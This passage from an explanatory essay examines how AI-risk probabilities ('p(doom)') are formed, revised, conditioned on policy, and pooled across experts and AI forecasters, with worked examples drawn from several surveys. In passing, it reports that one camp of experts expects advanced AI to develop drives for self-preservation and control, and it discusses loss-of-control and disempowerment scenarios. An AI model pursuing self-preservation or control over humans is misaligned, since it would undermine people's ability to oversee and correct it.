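The critic replies that if Haley notices something word-like about the string, it is part of her evidence, and she can decide beforehand how much it should count. If she doesn't notice it, it can't guide her. Once her prior covers everything she might notice, the predictable rise disappears.

A commenter adds that a bettor could make money from Haley. With Dorst's figures, he could buy a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents before the search, and also agree to pay her 42 cents for a $1 ticket on tails, which is what she expects it to be worth after the search. He would pay 92 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Haley could refuse to fix the second price in advance, but she seems to have little reason to turn down an offer slightly above what she expects the ticket to be worth. The critic's case seems stronger, at least as an account of ideal reasoning,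 but Dorst may still have described how careful people with limited attention behave.

Forgetting also produces predictable changes. If an alarming report raises Maya's credence to 15%, and she expects to forget most of the report within a year, she can predict that her credence will fall. She has no reason to lower it today, because she will know less then than she does now. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a formula can lose information in a similar way. The baseball site Fangraphs estimates a team's chances from the results of past games in similar situations. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, while teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time. An estimate based only on the current score will fall from 100% to 75% when a team that led 2–0 concedes a run, even though teams that have led 2–0 always win.

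Finally, the claim may have changed. If Hubinger said in 2027 that the risk was still 10% "within the next decade", he would mean by 2037. With a constant yearly risk and no new evidence, that figure should stay at 10%, while his probability for the original deadline of 2036 should fall to about 9%. Retellings can also make an estimate appear to change when it hasn't, as when Shendruk moved Hubinger's deadline to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) credits Amodei with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although his answer specified neither extinction nor a deadline.

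### What drifting forecasts of AI risk can show

People often change their minds publicly without giving numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The "now" suggests that his estimate rose, but without his earlier and current probabilities, nobody can tell whether the rise was larger than he should have expected.

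AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a large survey of AI researchers that the organisation ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome stayed at 5%. The researchers may have thought that earlier AI would be no more dangerous. Or individual rises and falls may have cancelled out, many people may favour 5% as an answer, or a different mix of people may have replied. The medians alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

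When a survey asks the same people again, a change in the average can't come from a change in who was asked. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of respondents changed their estimate by no more than a point, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

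The panel members all lived through the same nine months of AI news, so one surprising advance could have raised most of their estimates together. That makes the panel closer to one test of rationality than to 264 separate tests. If each person had received separate evidence, an average rise across so many people would suggest that they had started too low. The scale also measures importance, so a rise on it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone expects more harm.

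Conditional forecasts make drift easier to judge, because they record in advance how people expect to react. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of one by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Without either condition, the figure was 2%. If one person held all three opinions, and thought slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, she would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance:

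0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

If progress then turned out to be rapid, a rise from 2% to 5% would match her plan. A rise to 15% would need further explanation, such as other bad news or the delayed alarm that Carlsmith describes. A group's medians can be inconsistent even if each person's answers are consistent, so researchers would have to make this comparison separately for each respondent.

AI forecasters will provide much longer series of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, publishes new forecasts every week. A forecast that starts at 2% should have a total expected movement, measured as the sum of its squared changes, of only about 0.02 by the time the answer is known. If random variation in the models' answers moved the forecast by half a percentage point each week, its movement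 would exceed that total in about 15 years. Replacing one of the models might also cause a sudden jump unrelated to events in the world.

Researchers can test whether a language model's probabilities change predictably. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's first answer with its answer after longer reasoning or further evidence, and measures how well the first answer predicts the change. If high first answers tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the added reasoning or evidence is reinforcing the model's initial leaning. A change in its forecast of catastrophe would then partly reflect its first answer.

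## Probabilities of outcomes that our own choices will shape

An unconditional probability of catastrophe includes a forecast of what people will do about the danger. Maya might therefore lower her 10% next year without learning anything new about AI, if she found that governments were taking it more seriously than she had expected.

Suppose Hana and Felix agree about every danger. Both think that AI will cause a catastrophe with probability 30% if governments and laboratories respond weakly, and 2% if they respond strongly. But Hana gives a strong response a 20% chance, while Felix gives it 90%. By the law of total probability, their overall figures are

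Hana: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%

Felix: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

Anyone who saw only the totals would probably think that they disagreed about AI, but they disagree about politics.

The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that different expectations about how society will respond explain at least some of the gap between estimates of AI risk. It uses Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much societies adapt to a danger. But these expectations can't easily explain the largest gaps. To agree about the dangers with someone who puts the risk at 20%, a person who puts it at 0.12% would have to be almost certain of a strong response and think it would remove nearly all the risk.

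Stating the condition helps only if the condition is the right one. In the forum discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, people considered asking for the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter replied that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer could be far higher than the risk he expects. He had no objection to the question, but predicted that readers would keep mistaking the answer for a forecast.

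MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* can be misread in the same way. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, the experts gave an average probability of at least 10% to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since $100 billion of damage was enough. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards instead, only five risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%. The survey's summary gives no probability that the safeguards will be adopted, so neither set of estimates shows how likely the experts think these outcomes actually are.

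### Does the number encourage fatalism?

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the concept of a probability of doom "badly misleading". He takes the risk seriously, but thinks the outcome depends on choices people can still make, some of which would make doom almost inevitable and others extremely unlikely. He grew frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", a concept that can lead people into mistakes just by being used.

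Defenders of p(doom) reply that people often give probabilities to things they can influence. Leaders of a country at war want to know whether they are likely to lose, and a high probability of defeat may persuade them to change their strategy. A doctor can tell a smoker that he has a 30% chance of a heart attack and still advise him to quit.

They can add that most people have very little influence over AI. An engineer whose career could change the risk by 0.002 percentage points can treat her p(doom) as practically independent of what she does. But 5,000 such engineers could together change it by ten percentage points if their effects add up. The reply is even weaker for the head of a leading laboratory. Nielsen seems right about how some people use the number, but their mistake is to treat a forecast of their own behaviour as a fact about the technology. People who give separate figures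 for different choices are less likely to make this mistake.

### What experts expect under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for separate forecasts for each scenario in Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's forecasts for 2030 and 2100 alongside the 2050 forecasts given earlier. Each is the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

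| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures still include forecasts of what people will do. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

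The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as a fivefold increase in risk. The forecasts don't establish that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths, because rapid progress might also be a sign of other dangers, such as fierce competition between laboratories or governments that have decided not to interfere. The table shows how much risk the experts would see if they learned that progress had been rapid, which may differ from how much risk the speed itself would add.

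### When a pause looks dangerous

The difference can even reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe in every possible future, but governments mostly pause when something has alarmed them. Imagine 1,000 equally probable futures:

| Kind of future | Number | Risk in each | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, with a pause | 160 | 22% | 35.2 |
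| Calm, with a pause | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Alarming, no pause | 100 | 44% | 44 |
| Calm, no pause | 700 | 4% | 28 |

Catastrophe follows in 36 of the 200 futures with a pause (18%) and in 72 of the 800 without one (9%). The pauses do some good, but they happen in futures that were already dangerous, so comparing only these two rates would wrongly suggest that pausing doubles the risk. Hospitals similarly have high death rates because they admit sick people.

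To find the effect of a pause, we have to compare what would happen if governments paused in all 1,000 futures with what would happen if they paused in none. There are 260 alarming futures and 740 calm ones, so

risk if governments always pause = 0.26 × 22% + 0.74 × 2% = 7.2%

risk if they never pause = 0.26 × 44% + 0.74 × 4% = 14.4%.

Statisticians write the 18% as P(catastrophe | pause) and the 7.2% as P(catastrophe | do(pause)). The "do" means that someone causes the pause regardless of other conditions, rather than learning that it happened. The calculation behind the 7.2% works only if the level of alarm is the only thing that affects both the decision to pause and the danger. If pauses were also more common under competent governments, we would have to separate the futures by competence too.

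The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight applies this distinction to betting markets in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Futarchy is a proposal to choose policies by letting people bet on their results, with bets cancelled for any policy that isn't adopted. One of Dynomight's examples is a market on nuclear war if President Trump sends American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and the chance that a president willing to order one would do other dangerous things, so the price would exaggerate how much the no-fly zone added to the risk.

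Promising to follow the market doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two AI safety plans has the higher ticket price. A ticket pays $1 if its plan is adopted and works, and is refunded if its plan isn't adopted. Plan A has a 60% chance of working. Plan B either always works or always fails, and a trader is 59% confident that it works. She should prefer A as a policy but may pay more for a ticket on B. If other traders discover that B fails, its price will drop, the government will choose A and she will get her money back. If they discover that B works, its price will rise, the government will choose B and she will collect $1. A commenter objected that this reasoning fails if her own purchase could cause the government to choose B, because she could no longer count on a refund. That risk limits how far the price of a bad plan can rise, but it doesn't make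 the prices reliable estimates of what each plan would do.

AI forecasters may be able to help. As Alexander explains, forecasters can build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by holding the other relevant facts fixed and changing only the policy. Ten facts that could each be true or false make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. Nobody has yet shown that this works well. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

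### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about which kind of probability should guide a choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the best average results, given that the person chooses it. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* concludes that people who accept causal decision theory can't base their decisions on these markets. Robin Hanson, the economist who invented futarchy, replied to Dynomight that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional probability, but took no position on which.

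A government that knew only the 18% and the 9% should not pause under the evidential theory, but under the causal theory it should work out the 7.2% and the 14.4% and pause if halving the risk outweighed the drawbacks. A real government, however, would know whether it was alarmed, and under the evidential theory it must use that knowledge. An alarmed government would therefore compare a 22% risk with a pause to a 44% risk without one, and a calm government would compare 2% to 4%. Both theories would then favour a pause if its drawbacks were small enough.

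They still disagree when a choice is evidence of something that the person can neither observe nor affect. Suppose two laboratories reason so similarly that each one's decision is a good guide to the other's, although neither can influence the other. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both pause, 15% if only one does and 20% if neither does. The leaders of one laboratory think their rival is 80% likely to pause if they do, and 20% likely if they don't. On the evidential theory, the risk is

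0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% if they pause

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 20% = 19% if they don't.

On the causal theory, the leaders' decision can't change what the rival does, so they should use the same probability for it in both calculations. If that probability is 50%, the risk is 10% if they pause and 17.5% if they don't. Suppose they consider a pause worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least ten percentage points. On the evidential theory, a pause lowers the risk by 12 points, so they should pause, but on the causal theory it lowers the risk by only 7.5, so they should carry on.

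The 50% depends on how likely the leaders think they are to pause. If they are 50% confident they will, the rival's probability of pausing is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. If they are 90% confident, it is 74%. So the causal calculation seems to need a probability for the decision they are trying to make.

### Can people assign probabilities to their own choices?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that people cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while still deciding, a claim philosophers call "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, describes an argument of theirs that relies on the link between credence and betting. Suppose Maya is choosing between red and white wine, and prefers red by an amount worth 50 cents to her. If somebody offers her a $99 ticket that pays $100 if she orders white, she should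 buy it and order white, which leaves her 50 cents better off. She should be just as willing to pay $99 for a ticket on red. If these prices measured her credences, she would be at least 99% confident of ordering each wine, although she can order only one. Her willingness to buy the tickets reflects what she would do to win the money, so it doesn't measure what she expected to do without the bets.

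Spohn and Levi also think such probabilities don't help someone make the choice. That is plausible in the wine case, since Maya only has to compare how much she would enjoy each glass.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the claim that people can't have credences about a choice while they are deliberating about it. He argues that they are uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. They also usually know more about their own inclinations than onlookers do, so it would be odd if onlookers could have a credence about their choice and they couldn't. They would also lack credences about anything they believed depended on the choice. In one of his examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he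 will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry either. Similarly, if the claim were true, a president deciding whether to halt AI development might have no p(doom) until she had decided.

Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) notes that James Joyce, who devised the accuracy argument for the probability rules, also thinks people can have these credences. He holds that they are unusual because people who see themselves as free don't have to base them on past behaviour. A smoker who has failed to quit nine times can reasonably be confident of succeeding if she has just made up her mind, because her decision is evidence of what she will do.

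Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a more modest version of Levi and Spohn's claim. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, then found new evidence, which she is still thinking over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure. They think people deliberating about what to do are in a similar position, and that much of the dispute is about what to call a credence. Katia Vavova also thinks Hájek missed the best version of the claim.

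The president in this example can decide whether to halt AI development without settling the dispute. She mainly needs to know the risk if she halts it and the risk if she doesn't. The probability she assigns to halting it would matter only indirectly, as it did for the two laboratories. Outsiders such as Maya need a probability for the president's choice, and can assign one without difficulty.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

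The president might also read Maya's forecast. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, but its people repent and the city survives. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts generally can't be accurate, because people react to them and can make them false.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% minus half of whatever figure an influential panel announces, because higher figures lead to more precautions. If the panel announces 30%, the risk falls to 15%. If it announces 10%, the risk is 25%. The announcement is correct only if

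x = 30% − x/2,

which gives x = 20%. The panel could find this number by trial and error. Announcing 30% produces a risk of 15%, announcing 15% produces 22.5%, announcing 22.5% produces 18.75%, and so on towards 20%.

If the risk changes continuously with the announced probability, at least one announced probability matches the risk it produces. An announcement of 0% can't be higher than the resulting risk, and one of 100% can't be lower, so the announcement and the risk must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%.

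If people react suddenly to a forecast, there may be no correct forecast to announce. Suppose governments will pass emergency laws that cut the risk from 25% to 5% if a panel announces a figure above 15%, and will otherwise do nothing. Any figure up to 15% is too low, because the risk stays at 25%, and any figure above 15% is too high, because the risk falls to 5%. The panel therefore can't announce a correct figure, even if it knows exactly how governments will react. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast can also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved models of an economy.

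Recent work on "performative prediction", the study of forecasts that affect their own outcomes, offers a partial solution. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can remain calibrated even when a small change in the forecast sharply changes how people react, if they can choose their forecasts partly at random. In the example, the panel could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 15% or 15.1%. Half the time governments would do nothing and the risk would be 25%, and half the time they would act and it would be 5%. Over many such cases, the panel would announce about 15% and catastrophe would follow about 15% of the time.

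That would be little comfort in a single case, because the coin toss would decide whether humanity faced a risk of 25% or 5%. Perdomo's method also learns how people react by issuing many forecasts and observing the results, which nobody can do with extinction.

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be a bad one to make. Suppose Nielsen is right about fatalism, and a panel's announcement of 50% or more would cause so much despair that the risk rose to 90%, while any lower announcement would leave it at 20%. Both 20% and 90% would then be correct if announced. Assuming the forecast could be scored even after a catastrophe, the panel's expected Brier score would be 0.16 for announcing 20% and 0.09 for announcing 90%. Lower Brier scores are better, so the panel would expect a better score from announcing 90%, even though doing so would make the catastrophe more likely.

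Few forecasts have nearly this much influence. When they do, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts. In the example with emergency laws, the panel could announce that the risk is 25% without them and 5% with them. Both figures would stay correct however governments reacted, as long as the announcement affected the risk only through whether they passed the laws. The panel would have to make clear that it was forecasting the effect of the laws, not just how dangerous the world tends to be when governments pass them. Only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can check the other figure against what happened.

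## Averaging many people's probabilities

Suppose a government asks four advisers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction within ten years, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Officials who want a single number need a rule for combining the answers, a process statisticians call opinion pooling.

Linear pooling takes the ordinary average, (0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50)/4, or 15.3%. If officials trust some advisers more than others, they can use weights:

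pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. Geometric pooling works with odds instead. Officials multiply the four odds together and take the fourth root,

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/4) = 0.0326,

which is a probability of 3.2%. The median is the middle answer or, with an even number of people, the point halfway between the middle two. Here it is 5.5%.

The highest answer accounts for 12.5 of the 15.3 points in the linear average, while the lowest hardly affects it. Geometric pooling depends on ratios, so a very low answer matters as much as a very high one. The table shows what happens if one adviser changes their mind.

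| Answers | Linear | Geometric | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Lowest falls to 0.001% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Highest rises to 90% | 25.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

With the geometric mean, any adviser can bring the result down to zero by answering 0%, whatever the others think. Using the median protects officials from cranks, but it also gives little weight to an answer that is extreme because the adviser knows something the others don't.

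### What each rule preserves

Officials may want probabilities for lesser disasters too. Suppose Maya gives extinction 10%, a lesser disaster 80% and no disaster 10%, while Leo gives them 1%, 9% and 90%. Linear pooling gives a 5.5% probability of extinction, however Maya and Leo divide the remaining probability between the other two outcomes. Officials can therefore pool each outcome separately, and the results will still add up to 100%.

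In geometric pooling, officials multiply the two people's probabilities for each outcome, take the square roots and rescale the results to add up to 1. The pooled probability of extinction depends on which outcomes are listed. It is 3.2% if the list contains only extinction and survival, but 5.3% if it contains all three outcomes, even though neither person's probability of extinction has changed.

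Median probabilities for a set of outcomes may not add up to 100%. If there are three possible outcomes, and three people each give 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the total is 30%.

Geometric pooling does better when new evidence arrives. Suppose all four advisers agree that a test result is ten times as likely when extinction is coming as when it isn't. Officials could pool the advisers' original probabilities and then update the pooled probability, or let each adviser update and then pool. Geometric pooling gives 24.6% in both cases, because multiplying everyone's odds by ten multiplies the pooled odds by ten. Linear pooling gives 64% if officials pool first and 38% if the advisers update first.

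The results differ because pooling before updating treats the four advisers' views as rival theories. The test result was much more probable on the view of the adviser at 50% than on the others' views, so Bayes' rule raises that adviser's share of the weight from 25% to 58%. If the advisers update separately and officials then take a plain average, each adviser keeps a quarter of the weight.

No reasonable rule both lets people pool each event on its own and gives the same result whether they update on evidence before or after pooling. In 1981 Kevin McConway proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only linear rules have the first property, provided that an event keeps a probability of zero when everyone gives it zero. But a linear rule has the second property only if one person has all the weight. Christian Genest pointed out this conflict in 1984.

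Linear pooling can also make two events dependent when every expert considers them independent. Suppose two experts agree that the difficulty of alignment has no bearing on whether governments respond weakly. One gives 90% to "alignment is hard" and 90% to "governments respond weakly", while the other gives 10% to each. The first expert's probability that both are true is 81% and the second's is 1%, which average to 41%. The pooled probability of each event alone is 50%, so the probability of both would be 25% if they were independent. Given a weak response, the pooled probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 82% (0.41/0.50). Geometric pooling over the four combinations gives each 25%, which preserves the independence.

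Whether the 82% is a mistake depends on what officials think they are averaging. If they believe that one expert is right about everything but don't know which, a weak response is evidence that the pessimist is right, and they should worry more about alignment. If they only want to report what the experts think, the 82% is a mistake, because it implies a connection between the response and alignment that both experts deny.

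### Other people's numbers as evidence

A more ambitious approach, called supra-Bayesian pooling, treats each person's probability as a piece of evidence and applies Bayes' rule to it. Suppose two advisers both started at 1%. Each then read a confidential test report and moved to 10%, so each report multiplied the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. If the reports describe separate tests, which are independent given the outcome, officials should multiply the starting odds by 11 twice:

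1/99 × 11 × 11 = 1.22,

which is a probability of 55%. If both advisers read the same report, the right answer is 10%. A rule that uses only the two stated numbers can't be right in both cases, and linear pooling, geometric pooling and the median all give 10%.

Extremizing roughly corrects for forecasters having separate evidence. It moves the pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. Tetlock's team extremized forecasts in tournaments on geopolitical questions because a forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence tends to stay closer to 50% than someone who has seen all of it.

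The correction can be badly wrong for rare events. Squaring the odds turns the two advisers' 10% into 1.2%, when two separate reports should have raised it to 55%. Squaring would be correct if both advisers had started at 50% and the reports had lowered their estimates to 10%. Before extremizing, officials therefore need to know what probabilities people started with and how much of their evidence they share, and nobody knows either precisely for AI extinction.

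### Summary, group credence or estimate

A pooled number can summarise opinions. The advisers' median is 5.5% even if all four reasoned badly. A pooled number can also serve as the credence of a group, such as a cabinet that must choose one policy. Such a group needs probabilities that obey the usual rules, so it couldn't use the medians that add up to 30%. Readers of a headline probably take the number in a stronger sense, as an estimate of something outside the group, such as the chance of extinction or how strongly the evidence supports it.

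Even for a one-off event, the linear average always scores at least as well under the Brier score as the advisers do on average. If humanity survives, the four advisers' mean penalty is 0.065, and the penalty for their average forecast of 15.3% is 0.023. If humanity dies out, the mean penalty is 0.760 and the penalty for the average forecast is 0.718. The difference is 0.042 in both cases, which is the variance of the four answers. However, 15.3% isn't necessarily a good forecast. If humanity survives, the adviser who said 0.1% will have been far more accurate.

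To be a good estimate, an average needs errors that cancel. Suppose there is a right answer, and each person's answer equals the right answer plus a bias b that everyone shares plus a separate error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n answers is

b² + σ²/n.

If people's separate errors are typically 20 percentage points and their shared bias is 5, the average's typical error falls from about 21 points with one person to 5.4 with a hundred and 5 with ten thousand.

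In Todd's comparison, superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated AI progress, so an average of their forecasts would also have been too low. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. These forecasts were about the speed of AI progress rather than its danger, but they show that several groups can be wrong in the same direction at once.

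The choice of whom to survey can change the average more than the choice of pooling rule. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before it began, their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Differences in wording and answer format, and two years of AI progress, may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.

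### When there are two camps

Experts' views on AI may form clusters rather than vary randomly around a common answer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. One group tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

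Safety researchers and people in industry differed on whether "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry averaged 3.57. The average across all respondents was 3.13, which looks like indifference and doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

Field's survey didn't collect probabilities, so suppose one camp gives catastrophe 1% and the other 60%. If the camps are equally large, the linear average is 30.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 11%. One extra respondent could move the median to 1% or 60%. Surveying another thousand people from each camp wouldn't bring any of these numbers closer to the truth, because the members of a camp share an error if their view of AI is wrong. Someone who considers the two views equally likely to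 be right should still adopt 30.5%, by the law of total probability, but the size of the survey gives her no extra reason to trust that number.

The average also depends on whom the researcher invites. If only a tenth of the sample came from the worried camp, the average would fall from 30.5% to 6.9%. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who find the arguments unconvincing may stop reading about them.

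The evidence that experts fall into two camps is limited. Field found that certain beliefs go together, which would also happen if experts were spread evenly from calm to alarmed. In that case, the median would be steadier, but averaging still wouldn't remove an error that everyone shared.

### The 2023 survey and the Delphi study

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known average, from the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey. In that round, 655 researchers gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Their mean answer was 14.4% and their median was 5%. Both figures predate most of the recent progress in AI.

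Writers can quote the mean to alarm people or the median to calm them. The two differ so much because the answers were lopsided. At least half the researchers said 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 23.8% for the overall mean to be 14.4%.

Other groups of respondents saw different wordings. When asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, with no deadline, respondents gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The second event is a special case of the first, so no consistent person could think it more probable. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the combined figures can't be the credences of a rational group. The longer wording may have led respondents to imagine a vivid way for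 things to go wrong. Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey took it, though that is fairly normal for a survey this large.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of MIT's survey of 272 experts. The survey was a Delphi study, so the experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's answers and reasons. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers averaged these distributions. This kind of averaging, called linear pooling, suits the format because the averages for the five levels still add up to 100%.

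The experts on the panel gave, on average, a 21.5% probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations added no new safeguards. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much that mean might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't account for the possibility that such experts are too worried or too calm. Saeri and colleagues say that the means "summarize expert belief" and are not calibrated frequencies, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. Respondents rated only risks in their own fields, so some averages rest on as few as 34 people. They disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes.

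Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks that reached 10% into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens, since they didn't ask about the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10%, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, with independent risks, and 10% with risks that always happened together. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

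### Four AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four AI models rather than from people. At its launch in September 2026, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

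For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. Since the median was 6%, the two middle forecasts add up to 12%. The linear average of all four is 5.25%, and the geometric average is about 4.5% whatever the two middle forecasts were. The choice of averaging rule matters much less here than it did for the four advisers, because the models nearly agree.

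The four models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They come from two companies and have probably learned from much of the same text, including the same published estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model does its own web searches before it answers, but the searches may well lead to the same pages. The institute selects models by general capability on a benchmark index and keeps only one from each family to add some variety.

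One member can also move a median of four a good deal. When Harford wrote about AIRO soon after its launch, its figure for 2050 had fallen below 5%. A single model could have caused that fall by lowering its forecast about two points. AIRO's figure was still higher than the median of 2% that experts on the institute's LEAP panel gave on a similar question.

### A forecast of a vote

Researchers have to be sure what people's answers mean before averaging them. In its first report on the LEAP panel in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description at the end of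 2030. The experts had therefore forecast how a vote would split, not how likely each scenario was.

The two quantities can be quite different. Suppose Omar thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, he expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, he expects 15% to choose it anyway, since people will disagree about what counts. The share he should expect is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%.

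An honest 28% from Omar would therefore overstate his probability of rapid progress by eight points. Someone else could also answer 28% because she was certain that the panel would split that way whatever happened. Omar's best answer is 28% if the penalty is the squared error, but 15%, the more likely of the two results, if the penalty is the absolute difference between his answer and the result.

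The institute had good reason to ask about panelists' votes, because anyone can count them in 2030 and the institute can score the forecasts even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid. It accepted the criticism and corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But some experts probably gave their own probability of rapid progress without noticing the difference, and no change to the report can separate their answers from the others.

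### "Dissolving AI Risk"

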